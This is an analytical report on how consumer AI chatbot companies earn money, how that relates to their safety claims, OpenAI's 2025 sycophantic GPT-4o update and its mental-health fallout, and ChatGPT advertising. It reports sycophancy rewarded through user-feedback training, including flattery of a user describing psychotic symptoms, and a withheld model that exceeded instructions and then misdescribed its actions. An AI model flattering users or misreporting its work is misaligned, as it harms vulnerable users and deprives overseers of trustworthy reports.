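# Safety Branding and Commercial Incentives in Consumer AI Chatbot Companies

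## How chatbot companies earn money and what they promise about safety

Consumer AI chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language. Companies offer them directly to the public, usually through an app or website. A large language model, a statistical system that has learned patterns from vast amounts of text, produces the replies. The best-known chatbot is OpenAI's ChatGPT. Anthropic sells Claude, and Google has Gemini. Smaller firms such as Character.AI and Replika sell companion apps, which offer a friend, partner or character to talk to rather than a tool for tasks. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 14% use them for companionship or emotional support, according to the Pew survey cited in *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a technology commission of the Virginia legislature.

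Many consumer chatbot companies make safety claims, which are public statements that their chatbot, their conduct or their effect on users is safe, caring or trustworthy. They also need users, revenue and usually outside funding. Whether those needs work against the claims depends a good deal on who pays.

### Who pays

The simplest source of income is the subscription, a flat monthly fee for more messages, better models or no ads. Companies also sell advertising. OpenAI has run ads in ChatGPT since February 2026. According to PYMNTS's *The Revenue Models Behind Today’s Top AI Platforms*, they appear below the answers, with a label, on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan.

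Companies also sell their models to other businesses, often through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model. They usually charge by the volume of text. Such sales are Anthropic's main business, and PitchBook (2026) puts business customers at 80% of its revenue. Finally, a start-up may earn money by licensing its technology to a larger company. In a license-and-hire deal, the larger company also hires the start-up's leaders but does not buy the start-up. Google made such a deal with Character.AI in 2024.

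All this income may fall short of costs for years. Most people do not pay for a chatbot and many probably never will, according to the Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots*. Investors cover the gap in exchange for a share of a company they expect to be worth far more later. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026), a discussion paper for the European Policy Centre, describes how this happened in social media. In its account, venture capital paid for a good product at a loss, the product gained a critical mass of users, and the company then turned its attention from users to advertisers.

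### What one more message is worth

For a single user over a year, the money works out roughly like this:

yearly margin = subscription fees + advertising revenue − (cost per message × messages)

The cost per message is mostly the processor time and electricity needed to generate a reply, whereas a social network can show one more post for almost nothing. The formula excludes staff, marketing and the training of new models because one more message does not change those costs.

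In this invented example, a reply costs the company 2 cents, a subscription costs $20 a month and has no ads, and ads bring in 3 cents per message from a free user. All the figures in the table are also invented.

| User (invented figures) | Messages a year | Subscription | Ad revenue | Computing cost | Yearly margin | Effect of 1,000 more messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light subscriber | 2,000 | $240 | $0 | $40 | $200 | −$20 |
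| Heavy subscriber | 20,000 | $240 | $0 | $400 | −$160 | −$20 |
| Free user who sees ads | 4,000 | $0 | $120 | $80 | $40 | +$10 |

A subscriber becomes unprofitable at 12,000 messages a year, or about 33 a day. Each extra message changes the company's margin by *a* − *c*, where *a* is the advertising revenue from the message and *c* is its cost. An extra message from an ad-free subscriber always loses a little money because *a* is zero, while one from the free user makes money as long as *a* exceeds *c*. If ads brought in 1 cent per message instead of 3, the same free user would cost the company $40 a year, and more with further use.

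Companies' behavior is somewhat consistent with this arithmetic. In mid-2025 Anthropic cut the number of requests its paying subscribers could make, which Kahn (2025) called a stealth price rise in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*. OpenAI lets free users switch off ads if they accept fewer messages a day. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) use this arrangement as the starting point for an economic model of chatbot pricing in *Monetizing Intelligence*.

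A flat fee still gives the company a strong interest in keeping the customer. The usual measure is retention, the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month. For subscriptions, the closest equivalent is the renewal rate. If a fraction *r* of subscribers renews each year and each brings in a yearly margin *m*, a new subscriber is worth *m* + *mr* + *mr*² + … = *m*/(1 − *r*). For the light subscriber above, increasing the renewal rate from 50% to 80% raises that value from $400 to $1,000. Eliminating the entire $40 computing cost, with renewals still at 50%, would raise it only to $480.

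Subscribers who never open the app will eventually cancel, so a subscription company also tracks engagement, meaning how much and how often people use the product. Its incentive differs from an advertising company's in degree, because it needs enough use to secure the next payment, while an advertising company can keep earning from use well beyond that point. Business customers who pay by volume also bring in money with each message, but they see the bill and have a reason to ask whether the messages were worth it.

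Chatbot companies have a commercial reason to limit ads, because ads can drive users away. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, found that a company does best to show an ad only where the immediate payoff exceeds the long-term value of an ad-free answer, which comes from users who stay and users who later subscribe. In Ji and colleagues' model, ads fund decent service for people who would get none if subscriptions were the only income. Subscribers to ad-free plans are worse off in the same model, because the company weakens the plans just below theirs and can then charge more for the same ad-free service.

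Investors who value growth change this calculation again. If a company has 10 million free users who see no ads and cost $20 each per year (again, invented figures), it loses $200 million a year on them. But if investors expect each user to bring in $100 in later fees or ads, those users add $1 billion to the company's value, and it can cover the loss by selling new shares. The number of users therefore matters even when every message loses money. Growth matters in sales to businesses too. PitchBook rated the quality of Anthropic's revenue very highly, partly based on an estimate that existing business customers as a group pay about 40% more each year. It contrasted this with consumer companies, whose retention is "behavioral rather than contractual."

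A consumer company has to rely on the product itself to keep its users. Goutbeek argues that emotional attachment is an effective way to do this. Leaving Facebook means losing contact with friends, but people have no comparable tie to a chatbot unless they have grown fond of it.

### How a business goal reaches the model

Nobody has to instruct a model to keep people talking. Two routine procedures can have that effect.

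In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions of its product and compares what they do. If each group has a million people, and 70% of those with version A come back the following week compared with 71% of those with version B, chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. A company that judges by retention will release version B, but retention doesn't show whether the extra 10,000 people came back because they got better help or because they found it harder to stop.

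Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a chatbot on people's judgments of its replies. People compare pairs of replies, or users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. A second model learns to predict which replies they favor and scores new ones. Training then uses these scores as a reward signal to make high-scoring replies more likely. Because people tend to like praise and agreement, this can produce sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or the users' own interest.

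This kind of training pushes a model toward whatever the score measures, so JCOTS's description of it as optimizing for engagement is slightly too simple. Users who reward a pleasant chat may push a model in a different direction from experts who grade accuracy, and the company decides how much each counts. Business goals affect training through that decision, whether or not the company intends to manipulate users. The best-documented example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which the company withdrew within days because the model had become too flattering.

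### Three kinds of safety claim

Chatbot companies make three kinds of safety claims, and each needs different evidence. Some claims are about the model's behavior, for example that it will not explain methods of self-harm. Others are about the company's conduct, such as what it does with conversations, how it handles ads, and whether it keeps children out. The third kind is about effects on users, for example that they will feel less lonely or be in a better mood.

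Claims about a chatbot's behavior are the easiest to test, because anyone with an account can check them. Since a model's replies vary by chance, a tester needs to measure the failure rate over many conversations, including long ones, on the public version. Goutbeek cites researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate who posed as 13-year-olds and got harmful answers about self-harm from ChatGPT within two minutes, and much worse ones after an hour. JCOTS cites another study in which general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately to adolescents' mental health emergencies more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for companion chatbots. Such results go out of date when the company changes the model.

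Claims about conduct are harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, which it calls answer independence. A researcher could put the same questions to accounts with and without ads and compare the replies. That would catch a crude violation but miss any influence that reached both groups, for instance through training. Settling the matter requires access to internal records, which in practice means an auditor, a regulator or a court. Some conduct claims are also too vague to test. The paper *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* points out that governments and companies have no internationally accepted definition of responsible AI. It is hard to see what would disprove a claim like "we build AI responsibly," unlike a specific claim such as "we show no ads to children."

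Evidence about how chatbots affect users needs a comparison group, because lonely people often feel better after a while anyway. The strongest design is a randomized trial that runs for months, but much of the existing research is shorter. One experiment behind the claim that AI companions reduce loneliness measured the effect of a single 15-minute session. JCOTS reports that in a study of chatbots built for mental health treatment, symptoms improved after two months but the benefit was negligible after three. Goutbeek reports a randomized trial with 3,532 participants in which relationship-oriented AI increased emotional attachment. Participants assigned to more frequent use had no measurable gain in well-being but wanted to use the AI more.

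Evidence for one kind of safety claim does not support the others. For example, a chatbot could pass every test of how it responds to users in crisis and still make its regular users lonelier.

### Why buyers cannot easily check

Economists sort products by when a buyer can judge them. A buyer can inspect a shirt before paying and can judge a restaurant after the meal, but cannot fully judge a credence good even after using it. Darby and Karni introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), and the standard example is car repair. The car runs again, but the owner cannot tell whether it needed the new part, or whether the mechanic fitted one.

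Users notice a chatbot's price, speed and tone, but they cannot judge most aspects of its safety. They cannot tell how it would respond in a crisis that has not happened, what the company does with old conversations, or how lonely they would have been without it. Some aspects are easier to judge, and an attentive user may well notice flattery. eTrade for all's *Can we trust AI chatbots?* describes a consumer test in which every chatbot made something up, and 64% of participants said they would use theirs again.

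Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, put the problem into a formula. They studied a more reliable model that is also slower, and wrote its advantage in the eyes of the average buyer as

Δ = λ*v* − ℓ

where *v* is the real value of the added reliability, ℓ is the nuisance of slower service, and λ is the share of buyers who can understand the evidence for reliability. Everyone feels ℓ, but only the fraction λ takes *v* into account. With invented values of 10 for *v* and 3 for ℓ, the better model is worth 7 more to a user, before any difference in price. If only a fifth of buyers understand the evidence, Δ is −1 and the better model looks worse. Under some conditions both companies in their model then sell the inferior product, although buyers and sellers together would be better off if one of them did not. Honest certification does not prevent this if too few people can read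 the certificate.

A company that has paid for careful testing can earn deserved trust by saying so, but a company that has skipped the testing can publish the same safety claim at no extra cost, and most users cannot tell the two apart. Sellers also tend to disclose what flatters them, a problem that *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) discusses. In that paper's experiment, though, even a partial quality label helped people avoid bad systems.

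In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) found that one condition for keeping experts honest in a market for credence goods is that customers can verify what they received or the law holds sellers liable for inadequate treatment. For example, a driver can check that a mechanic replaced a part by asking for the old one. The closest equivalents for chatbots are independent audits and lawsuits, but JCOTS found independent, verifiable safety testing of commercial chatbots lacking.

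### The case that safety pays

There is a serious argument that commercial incentives favor safety more often than all this implies, with Anthropic as the main example. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Kahn that "businesses value trust and reliability," and that consumer companies tend to sell attention to advertisers, which gives them a reason to make products addictive. A manager at Salesforce, a business software company, said that its customers in finance and health care had pushed it toward Anthropic because they considered Claude more secure. In the year to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*.

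It is unclear how much of this is due to safety. Kahn attributes much of it to Claude's skill at writing code. And to a bank, safety mostly means that the model keeps information confidential, resists manipulation and follows instructions, which is different from whether talking to it benefits a lonely teenager.

Safety may also help a company hire and keep staff. Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it was putting commercial products ahead of safety. Goutbeek quotes a researcher who warned, when resigning from OpenAI, that ads built on users' private conversations could be used to manipulate those users. These are anecdotes, but such researchers are scarce, and losing them would matter to a company.

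The argument that a reputation for safety wins regulators' goodwill looks weaker, at least in the United States. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of playing up dangers to get rules that suited it. In its prospectus for a stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that its safety positions could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action," as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that he thought the company was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. If he is right, Anthropic expects shareholders to value its reputation for safety more than its spending on safety.

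Anthropic is also an imperfect test of what the public will reward, because comparatively few people use Claude. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

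## OpenAI's GPT-4o update and the return to a warmer ChatGPT

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and, on April 25, 2025, released an update that made it overly flattering. Before the release, users in tests liked the new version, but some OpenAI staff thought something was wrong with it.

There are two detailed accounts of that decision. OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) a week after the release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation published that November, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

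### How the update reached the public

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the Times that OpenAI began tracking usage systematically in early 2023, and that this was controversial among researchers who didn't see why it mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

For the April update, engineers built many candidate versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different training recipe. OpenAI picked the handful that scored highest on its intelligence and safety tests, then A/B tested them on a small number of users. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one candidate, which employees called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

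OpenAI also runs a "vibe check" before each launch, in which experienced staff talk to the new model and judge how it behaves. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did this for HH. A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off because it did too much to keep conversations going and praised users in over-the-top language, but OpenAI released it anyway.

The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had improved ChatGPT's "intelligence and personality." Users started complaining almost immediately. One jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe," and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a more worrying exchange, in which a user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT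 responded that it was proud of the user for speaking the truth.

Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday, it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

### What went wrong in training

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once. Some reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others reflect whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

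A simplified formula shows how this can happen without anybody touching the primary signal itself:

score = (1 − *w*) × *P* + *w* × *U*

Here *P* is the score from the primary signal, *U* is the score from user feedback, and *w* is the weight on user feedback. In an invented example, an honest reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 4 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 6 and 7. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

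| Weight on user feedback (*w*) | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.2 | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| 0.35 | 6.6 | 6.35 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 |

Once *w* passes 0.4, the flattering reply scores higher and training makes flattery more likely. The example also fits OpenAI's explanation that several changes looked beneficial separately but may have led to more flattery when combined. If *w* starts at 0.2 and two changes each add 0.15, the honest reply still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering reply scores higher after both. The other changes in the April update concerned ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher training data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

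A few days earlier, in a shorter explanation titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is partly sensible, since a thumbs-up records how a reply felt at the time. But HH also did better on daily return, which takes longer to measure than a click, so a somewhat longer view may not have led OpenAI to a different choice.

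### Where the two accounts differ

The accounts agree that OpenAI gave good metrics more weight than its testers' unease when it launched the update. The company said it launched the model because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model," and that this was the wrong decision.

The two accounts differ on how clearly anyone had identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and some had said the model felt slightly off. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both could be true if the discussion never made it into the formal test results. Still, OpenAI's account suggests the company missed the problem, while in the Times's version the responsible team saw it and was overridden.

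OpenAI was also less specific about the "positive signals" than the employees who spoke to the Times. It said that its A/B tests in general measure thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns". The employees specifically mentioned users returning daily. Neither account includes the size of HH's advantage or the name of the person who approved the release.

The third difference concerns the restored model, which OpenAI described as having "more balanced responses." It was a version from late March that employees called GG, and according to the Times it also had problems. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding. It therefore replaced a sycophantic model with a somewhat less sycophantic one, which again became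 the default for hundreds of millions of people.

OpenAI's published rules for model behavior prohibited sycophancy, but its release process at the time included no test for it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. Georgetown Law connects the failure to departures of safety staff and shorter safety testing at OpenAI over the preceding year. The timing fits, but it is hard to know how much these changes mattered. The existing staff noticed that something was wrong with HH, and OpenAI gave their judgment too little weight.

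After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behavior and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. In July 2025, Georgetown Law found that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

Some evidence since then suggests that OpenAI meant it. In September 2026 it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar," according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reported that tests had found the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then inaccurately describe what it had done. Deception was on the 2025 list of behaviors that could block a launch, so this counts in OpenAI's favor. The situation in April 2025 was somewhat different, though, and the harder test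 would be whether the company would hold back a model because users love it.

### People in crisis

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. One was Adam Raine, a California teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. His parents sued OpenAI in August. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

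HH was public for only a few days, so it cannot explain most of these cases. GG and other versions of GPT-4o are more likely to have been involved. Cases collected by reporters cannot show how common such crises are, or how many would have happened without a chatbot. OpenAI could not easily answer those questions either, because in early 2025 its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of distress.

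Some staff had worried about this kind of harm for years. In 2020 OpenAI supplied the model behind Replika, and employees argued over whether that was too risky for vulnerable users. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at the company, tested how the model handled questions about suicide and eating disorders and found some responses disturbing. Krueger told the Times that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

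### The research on heavy users

A month before the HH release, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab finished the company's first research on users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT. One part examined ordinary use, and the other was an experiment.

For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 4,076 users and ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to detect signs such as pet names, requests for support and expressions of affection. Only a minority of ordinary voice-mode users considered ChatGPT a friend, and the same was true of the heaviest users. Among about 6,000 heavy users, most rarely or never triggered a given classifier, but those in the top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few did so in more than half of their conversations.

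*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, in which researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or free choice). Participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that causes trouble elsewhere in life.

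On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the study but also socialized slightly less. Those who used ChatGPT the most did worse on all four measures: they were lonelier, socialized less, depended more on the chatbot and had more problematic use.

This last result, which gets the most attention, is a correlation. The researchers randomized the version and the topic but not the amount of use, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonelier people may have used ChatGPT more. People who started with less social contact went on to use it slightly more, which is a little evidence for the second explanation. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how people were doing at the start, but this cannot account for later events, such as a breakup in the second week, that cause both loneliness and late-night chatting. The relationship is also modest, since the correlation between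 time spent and change in socializing was −0.217, and time spent therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation (0.217² ≈ 0.047).

The engaging voice results bear on the later argument over ChatGPT's warmth. People assigned to that voice spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day talking to the chatbot, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. For a given amount of use, they were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, so a warmer manner was not harmful in itself in this experiment. However, that comparison holds usage time constant, and the engaging voice increased usage time, so a company that makes its chatbot warmer gets both effects.

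The experiment had other limits:

- It had no group that went without a chatbot, so the average changes could reflect the season or the holidays.
- Of the 2,539 people recruited, only 981 finished, and those who dropped out may have been different.
- The outcomes were self-reported, and four weeks is short.
- The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, while some people in the Times investigation spent many hours a day with ChatGPT.

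The study also used GPT-4o from before the spring 2025 updates, so it cannot show how HH or GG affected users. It did give OpenAI a reason to look at the heaviest users separately instead of relying on averages. OpenAI conceded in its post-mortem that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process.

### How many users show signs of distress

In October 2025 the company published its first estimates of how common these problems were. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million.

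The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* puts the total at about three million people a week. That is roughly the sum of the three groups, but OpenAI noted that some people fall into more than one, so the real total is lower.

The estimates are rough. OpenAI warned that they could change materially as its methods improved, and that detecting such rare conversations means accepting some false alarms. They also do not show whether ChatGPT caused or worsened anything, since many people have these symptoms anyway. They cover a period after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a more cautious model in August 2025, and there is no equivalent figure for the spring.

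Altman described the people at risk as a very small percentage of users in fragile mental states. Mental health professionals told the Times that this may understate the problem, because 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. Their estimate covers everyone who might be susceptible, while Altman's covers only people who show signs in a given week.

Percentages this small help explain why an A/B test would miss the harm. If a company tested two versions on 100,000 people each, about 70 people in each group would show signs of psychosis or mania in a week at OpenAI's rate. If the new version raised that by a fifth, the count would be 84, and a gap of 14 could easily be due to chance. A one-point rise in the share of users who return would show up clearly, and in April 2025 OpenAI was measuring return rates but not signs of psychosis or mania.

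### A cooler model and Code Orange

GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, flattered users less and pushed back more against delusional beliefs. OpenAI updated it in October, and clinicians who compared the new version with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. On OpenAI's set of more than 1,000 hard mental health conversations, the October version behaved as intended in 92% of cases, compared with 27% for the August version. OpenAI chose these cases because models tend to fail them, so neither figure measures performance in normal use, but they suggest that the August version still needed substantial improvement.

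Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, also found that GPT-5 recognized mental health problems better than GPT-4o did, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

Many users hated the change. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had felt human. OpenAI partially restored the old model within 24 hours, according to NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?* (2025). The company later said it did so after feedback from some Plus and Pro subscribers, who needed more time to switch and liked GPT-4o's warmth.

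In mid-October Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues," so it could relax some restrictions. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid," "quirky" or "friendly," and verified adults would later be able to have erotic conversations.

The same month, Turley sent all employees a message declaring a "Code Orange." According to four employees who had access to it, Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users, so a 5% increase meant at least ten million more.

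Users had been asking for a warmer ChatGPT since August, and the order of events within October is unclear, so the growth target was not clearly the cause of the change. But ChatGPT's leaders evidently saw its coolness as a commercial problem. In December Altman declared a "code red," which Gizmodo described as one step up from Code Orange. OpenAI paused work on advertising and shopping agents to concentrate on ChatGPT itself, including more personalization. TechRadar's *Sam Altman declares a 'code red' for ChatGPT as Gemini usage surges* quotes Turley as writing that the aim was to keep growing while making ChatGPT "feel even more intuitive and personal."

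ChatGPT kept growing, but more slowly than OpenAI had hoped. It had close to 1 billion weekly users in late July 2026, seven months after the company had expected to reach that number, according to The Information.

A chatbot can be warm without being sycophantic, just as a friend can be kind and still tell you that your business plan is bad. In practice, though, it may be difficult to train a model to be warm without making it somewhat sycophantic. NYU Stern cites a July 2025 paper from the Oxford Internet Institute which found that optimizing language models for warmth made them less reliable. However, OpenAI's October figures show fewer bad responses on emotional reliance at about the time it brought back friendlier personalities, so this was not simply a return to GPT-4o. Those figures are for the default model, and users who select "friendly" may get different results. The users most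 inclined to select it may well be those who are already attached to the chatbot.

### Erotic content and the end of GPT-4o

In 2021, after the dispute over Replika, OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content. Altman's October 2025 plan would have lifted that restriction for adults in ChatGPT. When critics objected, Altman replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The argument from personal freedom is reasonable, but the plan also had a commercial side. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had probably seen "a strong demand signal from users."

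OpenAI first scheduled the adult-content feature for December 2025 and then for early 2026, according to Parameter. In March 2026 it shelved the plan indefinitely after opposition from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on the effects first, NDTV reported. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date and the existing restrictions remained, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

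Some of OpenAI's investors apparently thought the feature would cost the company more than it brought in, which doesn't fit the view that investors always push for more engagement.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. In its announcement two weeks earlier, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. It added that complaints about losing GPT-4o had directly shaped the next two models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came with controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is a few hundred thousand people, and some of them protested loudly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described users in revolt, partly over what they saw as the newer model's cold personality, but this time OpenAI did not bring GPT-4o back.

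On August 18, 2026, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for users it identifies as 13 to 17 and barred it from suggesting that it has personal feelings for the user. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, called this an admission that OpenAI knows its adult product is harmful and could fix it. That doesn't quite follow, since there are good reasons to protect teenagers from things that adults may choose. But the restriction does show that OpenAI treats simulated affection as a risk for some users and can limit it.

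### The case for "healthy engagement"

OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement." Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company tracks return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT "useful enough to come back to." Return visits are some evidence of usefulness, since people stop using tools that don't help them, and their behavior is often more reliable than their survey answers.

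HH also brought people back, so by OpenAI's own measure it was the more useful model, yet OpenAI withdrew it within days. A target for daily active users has the same weakness as retention, because it does not show why people come back. Such a target is also compatible with OpenAI's separate promise not to optimize for time spent, since a user who stays for a minute counts as much as one who stays for five hours.

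OpenAI's conduct is better than this measure alone suggests. It released a cooler GPT-5, retired GPT-4o despite loud objections and added tests for emotional reliance to its standard safety checks. Some safety work may also do little harm to its business. When OpenAI tested safety summaries, a later feature that helps ChatGPT recognize dangers that become clear only over time, users showed no meaningful preference for replies with or without it. The difficult decisions are about traits that users notice and enjoy, and the company has gone back and forth on those.

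OpenAI could make "healthy engagement" checkable by reporting it alongside growth. It already distinguishes healthy use from worrying attachment in its safety tests, and its 0.15% estimate shows that it can measure such attachment at least roughly. If it published that figure with every major model, outsiders could see whether more people were returning to ChatGPT because of worrying attachment.

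Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the complaints present sycophancy as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users and increase engagement. Both accounts of the April 2025 update instead show that OpenAI produced a flattering model, HH, by accident, saw that users came back to it more often, and released it despite the doubts of the team responsible for its tone.

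## Advertising in ChatGPT and Anthropic's refusal of it

OpenAI's promise not to optimize for the time people spend in ChatGPT became more important in January 2026, when the company announced that it would show ads in the product. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic promised to keep ads out of Claude and bought Super Bowl commercials to publicize the promise. The two companies disagree about whether ads can appear beside a chatbot's answers for years without influencing the chatbot.

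### OpenAI's five principles

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out five principles on January 16, before the company had shown a single ad:

- **Mission alignment:** ads serve OpenAI's mission by making AI more accessible.
- **Answer independence:** ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and they are always separate and clearly labeled.
- **Conversation privacy:** OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
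- **Choice and control:** users can turn off personalization and clear the data used for ads, and there will always be a way to avoid ads, including an ad-free paid plan.
- **Long-term value:** OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

The same post described narrower limits for the first test. Only logged-in American adults on the free and Go plans would see ads, which would appear at the bottom of answers, match the current conversation, and avoid sensitive or regulated topics "like health, mental health or politics." OpenAI has since kept the wording of the principles but changed most of these limits.

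### From a US test to 89 countries

Altman's "code red" in December 2025 briefly paused the ad project, but the US test began on February 9, 2026. OpenAI charged $60 per thousand views and asked advertisers to commit at least $200,000, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The first ads were small sponsored links. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, Battelle (2026), a longtime writer on the internet business, thought they looked fairly harmless and compared the launch to Google's 25 years earlier. But Battelle also noted that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new "formats, objectives and buying models," and expected the result to make Instagram look tame.

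OpenAI soon used that right. By late March the test had passed an annualized run rate of $100 million (recent revenue scaled to a full year), and the company had picked a former Meta advertising executive to lead the business. In May it opened a self-service tool to small advertisers. On August 31, in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), it announced a run rate of $1 billion. In September it began testing ads that lead to a conversation with the advertiser's chatbot, and in October it announced picture ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image.

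OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October 21, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries, and reports 20,000 advertisers in late August. OpenAI's 100,000 includes every advertiser that has ever run a campaign, so the number active at any one time may be much lower.

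### How the system picks an ad

When someone asks ChatGPT for an easy dinner for eight, one system writes the answer and another looks for an ad. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the second system roughly as follows:

1. It turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and uses them to find ads on similar subjects.
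2. A language model trained for this job reads the chat and nominates candidates.
3. Filters check each candidate's relevance and likely engagement, apply the policy and targeting rules, and remove duplicates and ads that have used up their budget.
4. An auction chooses the winner and sets the price.
5. A last check drops ads that seem inappropriate or arrive too late, and a separate model writes a neutral introduction for the ad.

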